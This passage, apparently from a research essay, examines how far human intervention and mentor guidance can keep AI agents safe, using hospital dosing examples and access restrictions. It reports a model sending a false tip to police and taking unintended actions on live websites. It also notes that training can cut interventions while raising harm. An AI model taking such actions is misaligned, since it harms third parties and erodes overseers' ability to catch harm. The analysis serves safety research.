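One objection is that all these methods need someone who avoids catastrophe. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor wouldn't cause it. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly does too.

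This is often a weaker requirement than recognizing danger in an agent's plans, because people can stay safe by doing what has worked before. But the nurse doesn't meet it in the case of the kidney patient. She would give the normal dose herself, so an agent that asked her would learn to give it. If other patients had already suffered the same unnoticed harm, the overdose wouldn't be a new event, so pessimism about new events wouldn't prevent it.

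A mentor's safe habits may also stop being safe after the agent changes her surroundings. Suppose the agent has rewritten most of the hospital's software and then asks the IT manager to install an update. Her usual procedure worked on the old system, but it could now delete records that the new system needs.

The agent also has to detect when to ask for help. A patient with failing kidneys may resemble hundreds of earlier patients except for one laboratory value, and an agent that measured similarity by the wrong features would not flag the case as unfamiliar. Saunders and colleagues note that an algorithm that decides when to call the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. They suggest that in slower tasks the algorithm could hold back any suspicious action until a person has time to evaluate it. This would remove the time pressure, but the person would still have to recognize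 the harm.

### Restricting what the agent can reach

Developers can also address unrecognized harm by limiting the damage any action can do. After the false tip to the Philadelphia police and other unintended actions by its models on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. That restriction would have prevented the model from sending the tip, whether or not anyone was watching.

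In the numerical example, a restriction that reduces the harm from 100 to 10 lowers the required recognition rate from 0.91 to 0.1. Restrictions usually make the agent less useful. If this one also halved the gain from a harmless action, the required rate would be 0.55, which is still far easier to achieve than 0.91.

Somebody still has to see that a kind of access is dangerous, but they can do so in advance and for a whole class of actions, without having to identify the one form submission in thousands that does harm. Carey and Everitt mention the related approach of training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, which designers can do without knowing exactly what people value.

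Restrictions do little about harm that passes through an agent's ordinary output. The faulty dosing code reaches patients when the manager installs it, so removing the agent's internet access would not prevent the harm. The hospital could limit the damage by using the new code on one ward first, but if nobody there recognized the overdoses, the hospital would then use the code on every ward. Testing an agent without internet access also provides little evidence about what it would do with access, which makes it harder to decide when to lift the restriction.

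### Three meanings of "stopgap"

Calling intervention a stopgap could mean that it is useful until something replaces it. Milli and colleagues take this view of obedience. But it is hard to find a replacement that doesn't depend on the same human judgment. Their robot learns what people want from human orders, and the agents that ask for help depend on a mentor. A replacement would need knowledge of harm from another source, such as measured outcomes, formal checks or an agent's own understanding of the world.

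A harsher meaning is that intervention is already falsely reassuring. This is true wherever people take a lack of interventions as proof of safety. Participants in the coding study were confident in most of the faulty programs they handed over, and training can reduce interventions while increasing harm. The reassurance becomes dangerous when it leads people to give the agent more power. If a hospital responds to a quiet month by letting an agent make decisions where a mistake does 100 units of harm instead of 10, its supervisors need a recognition rate of 0.91 instead of 0.1, and the quiet month doesn't show that they have it.

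The third meaning is that intervention is permanently useful but never sufficient. Models of deference support the claim that it is permanently useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted might not know a fact that made its plan disastrous, although Garber and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need to wait if the person knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Both models assume that the agent shares the person's goals, and an off switch matters more if it doesn't.

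The claim that intervention-based safety is never sufficient is too strong for low-stakes work, where even a supervisor who misses most harm may be good enough. The claim fits best where one missed action could do irreversible damage and nobody can independently measure how much the supervisor misses.
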